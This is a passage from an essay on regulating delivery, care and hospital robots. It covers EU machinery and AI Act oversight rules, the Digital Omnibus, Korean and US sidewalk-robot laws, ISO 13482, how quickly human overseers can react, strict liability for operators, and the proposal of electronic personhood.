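The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine or use it themselves. It applies from 20 January 2027. Sidewalk delivery robots and hospital carts probably count as machinery, while many household robots, such as ordinary robot vacuums, fall under other EU product laws.

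The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a mobile machine with a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must stay in an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that could create a danger, or both. A public sidewalk can't be fenced off, so a delivery robot has to rely on detection.

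Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information remotely. The supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start or move to a safe position. These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run.

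The regulation would probably treat a remote operator who steers a robot around roadworks as a driver using remote control, for whom other requirements apply. For example, a remotely controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive. A robot with variable autonomy may therefore have to meet both sets of requirements, and its log should record which role the person had at each moment.

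The supervisor must get "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and an alert about any present or impending danger that requires intervention. If a new robot misread a red light in 2027 without sending an alert, an injured passenger could argue that the missing alert broke a mandatory safety rule. Such a breach would create a presumption of defect in her product claim. The maker would presumably reply that no robot can be designed to send alerts about every mistake it fails to detect.

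These European Union provisions set no maximum number of machines per supervisor and define supervision as non-permanent, so it can be lawful for one person to supervise twenty robots. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself, even when a person gives it orders. A maker therefore can't rely on the supervisor to make up for a missing obstacle sensor.

The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that makers can show the authorities that they comply. This requirement falls short of the event recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed, because the data is meant for checking the product and an injured person has no automatic right to it.

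### The AI Act's oversight article and the Digital Omnibus

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

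An autonomous robot covered by product-safety laws is high-risk only if its AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product requires an independent conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that only improves efficiency, convenience or automation has no safety function. But a component also counts if its failure endangers people, so software that reads traffic lights could still qualify.

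The Omnibus made a larger change by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so Article 14 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of machinery. Most delivery robots, cleaning robots and hospital carts will therefore fall outside its direct scope. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

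| Robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date for the oversight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot or hospital cart that counts as machinery | No, corresponding machinery rules will apply if its AI is high-risk | By 2 August 2028 |
| Care robot that is a medical device and needs independent assessment | Yes, if its AI is a safety component or the device itself | 2 August 2028 |
| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Yes, in most cases | 2 December 2027 |

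Other product laws on the list, such as the one for radio equipment, could still bring a few more robots under the AI Act's requirements. These were originally due to apply in August 2026 to uses that the act lists separately, such as emotion recognition, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products, but the European Union postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Makers that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements.

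The Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reporting could improve the poor accident data on robots. But these rules do not include Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. A maker would have to build a robot that people can oversee, while no corresponding rule would require the delivery company to employ enough trained people to oversee it. National workplace law may fill some of this gap, but it protects employees better than it protects pedestrians.

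The law would treat a medication robot differently if it counted as a medical device. The care company that rents it out would probably be a deployer, and it could hardly meet its oversight duty by assigning a patient with dementia to oversee the robot.

### Korea and the United States

South Korea's traffic law treated delivery robots as vehicles, which kept them off sidewalks, so the country first allowed them through exemptions for individual trials. Companies had to apply for permission and accept conditions, which in early trials typically included having a staff member accompany the robot. Some of the hidden field operators in Seoul may therefore have been there partly to meet this requirement, although the companies chose to hide them.

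Since November 2023, a company can get an outdoor robot certified instead. The robot may weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, with lower speeds for heavier models. It must pass 16 kinds of safety test, including one for using pedestrian crossings, and the operating company must have insurance or similar cover. Traffic law now treats certified robots as pedestrians. Whoever operates one must control it correctly and avoid endangering others, or pay a small fine. With a mostly autonomous fleet, it isn't obvious whether this duty falls on the company or on the employee at the screen.

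The United States has no national law specifically for sidewalk robots, so states and cities set very different conditions. Their original laws show three approaches to human oversight:

- **Florida (2017)** allows robots that can operate with or without a person's active control or monitoring. They must obey pedestrian signals, and the company needs at least $100,000 of insurance.
- **Washington State (2019)** requires a person to control or monitor the robot's navigation and operation, but sets no limit on how many robots that person may handle.
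- **San Francisco (2017)** required a human operator within 30 feet (about nine metres) of each test robot, limited speed to three miles an hour and allowed each company only three robots.

Korea requires robots to be tested and certified, whereas San Francisco required a person to accompany them. A company pays for certification once per model but for an attendant on every trip, so Korea's rules make it much easier to run a large fleet. However, a test at one crossing can miss problems that arise at another, such as those caused by a nearby advertisement.

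Florida's insurance minimum also looks low. A $100,000 policy would cover less than two-fifths of the $261,200 that *CostNav* assigns to a serious injury before adjusting for the robot's weight, and an accident involving a bus could injure several standing passengers.

### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is an international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots (which fetch things or do household tasks), physical assistant robots (which support a person's movements) and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, toys, industrial robots, flying robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

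A maker who follows the standard identifies hazards, removes them through design where possible, adds protective measures against those that remain and warns users about any risk still left. The hazards include collisions, loss of balance, battery faults and wrong autonomous decisions. A robot can make a wrong decision even when every part works, for example by mistaking a glass door for an open passage.

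The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Under the EU's older machinery rules, makers who followed the European version were presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers. The standard fits a robot that brings water to a resident much better than one that crosses roads, although the draft revision extends it to service robots more generally. It concerns the machine, so a certificate can't show that a care home has enough staff at night to respond to the robot.

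### Does the overseer have time and means?

Human oversight can prevent an accident only if the person can finish intervening before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + transmission delay < time until harm

San Francisco's attendant had a reasonable chance of intervening in time. A robot travelling at three miles an hour moves about two metres in the second and a half that a nearby person takes to press a stop button, and that person can then pull it off the road. A remote operator in Tallinn would have had about two seconds to react, without an alert.

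If the law only requires a person to monitor the robot, a company can comply by putting an employee's name on a rota. If the robot then runs a red light, the failure can be treated as that employee's mistake. The employer would usually have to pay for it, so the victim may be fully compensated. But the legal duty can still create a moral crumple zone, because the employee can lose their job or face a police interview.

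Oversight duties still have a use. A remote operator can sensibly decide whether a stopped robot should wait, turn back or get help from a colleague on the street. After a collision, an operator can keep the robot from driving off. Operators have more time for these decisions, provided that the robot stops safely and signals that it needs help.

Regulators could test oversight the way they test brakes. They would stage failures at the busiest time of day, including some that trigger no alert, and measure how long a person takes to make the robot safe. A company that wanted to assign more robots to each operator would have to pass the test again with the larger number. Where no person could react in time, regulators should require a technical safeguard, such as a direct connection to the traffic lights. The EU's machinery rules already take this approach for safety functions, but they don't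 require staffing to be tested.

### Strict liability for operating companies

The operating company chooses the routes, the hours and the number of robots per operator, and it keeps the savings. The best argument for strict liability is that it makes the company pay for the accidents too. In the earlier calculation, going from 20 to 36 robots per operator saved about 20 cents per delivery. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra accidents cost victims 30 cents per delivery. Under fault liability, if a court considers 36 robots reasonable, the company pays none of that 30 cents and goes to 36. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 cents per delivery by doing so and has a reason to stay at 20.

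An injured person also wouldn't have to explain what a careful operator would have done. She would still need to prove that the robot caused her injury, which is easy after a collision but harder if she fell while avoiding the robot.

Critics object that strict liability could deter useful robots. Suppose robots cause 10 cents of harm per delivery and human couriers cause 20, but couriers pay for only the 8 cents that result from their own fault. Under strict liability, the robot company would pay the full 10 cents, more than its competitor, while causing half the harm. This is a good objection to treating robots more strictly than the vehicles they replace, but it is weaker where the alternative is a motorcycle already covered by strict liability.

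The cost of injuries may also be small. Starship's reported incidents suggest roughly one accident with injuries per five million deliveries. At $261,200 per accident, the cost is about five cents per delivery, or 1.5 percent of the $3.49 fee in *CostNav*. If only one accident in ten becomes public, the cost rises to 52 cents, or 15 percent of the fee, which could make some services unprofitable. The calculation treats every accident as one serious injury, so it may be too high for scrapes and too low for a crash like the one in Tallinn. Better accident data would help settle the argument about deterrence.

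Lawmakers would also have to decide who the operator is. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission distinguished two kinds of operator. One mainly decides on and benefits from the use of a technology, while the other continuously defines its features and supports it in the background. The group recommended holding whichever has more control over the risk strictly liable. For a rented medication robot, this would usually be the care company or the maker, not the family. The German assessment of 2001 had reached a different answer, under which an owner would pay only if at fault.

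In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission proposed fault-based liability instead and later withdrew the proposal. Member states can still introduce strict liability for operating robots, because the new product liability directive doesn't affect national liability on grounds other than a defect. The case for doing so is strong for robots on public streets, because pedestrians don't choose the risk and can't inspect the software. Ideally, insurance would be compulsory and the same rule would apply to comparable vehicles.

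### Electronic personhood

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. A victim could then sue the robot without having to work out which of several companies was responsible. Supporters could point out that companies are also legal persons, although they have no feelings or conscience.

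A company has assets, and its managers can change its behaviour when it loses a lawsuit. A robot with legal personality would have only the money people had set aside for it. If its maker gave it €10,000 and it caused €200,000 of harm, the victim would lose €190,000 unless the law also made someone else pay. The maker would also have less reason to improve the software. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personality for robots in 2018, the European Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself said AI systems did not need it.

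Compulsory insurance can give victims a single place to claim compensation without making the robot a legal person. The insurer can also charge more for a fleet with too few operators, whereas a robot that held its own money could not change how many operators the fleet has.
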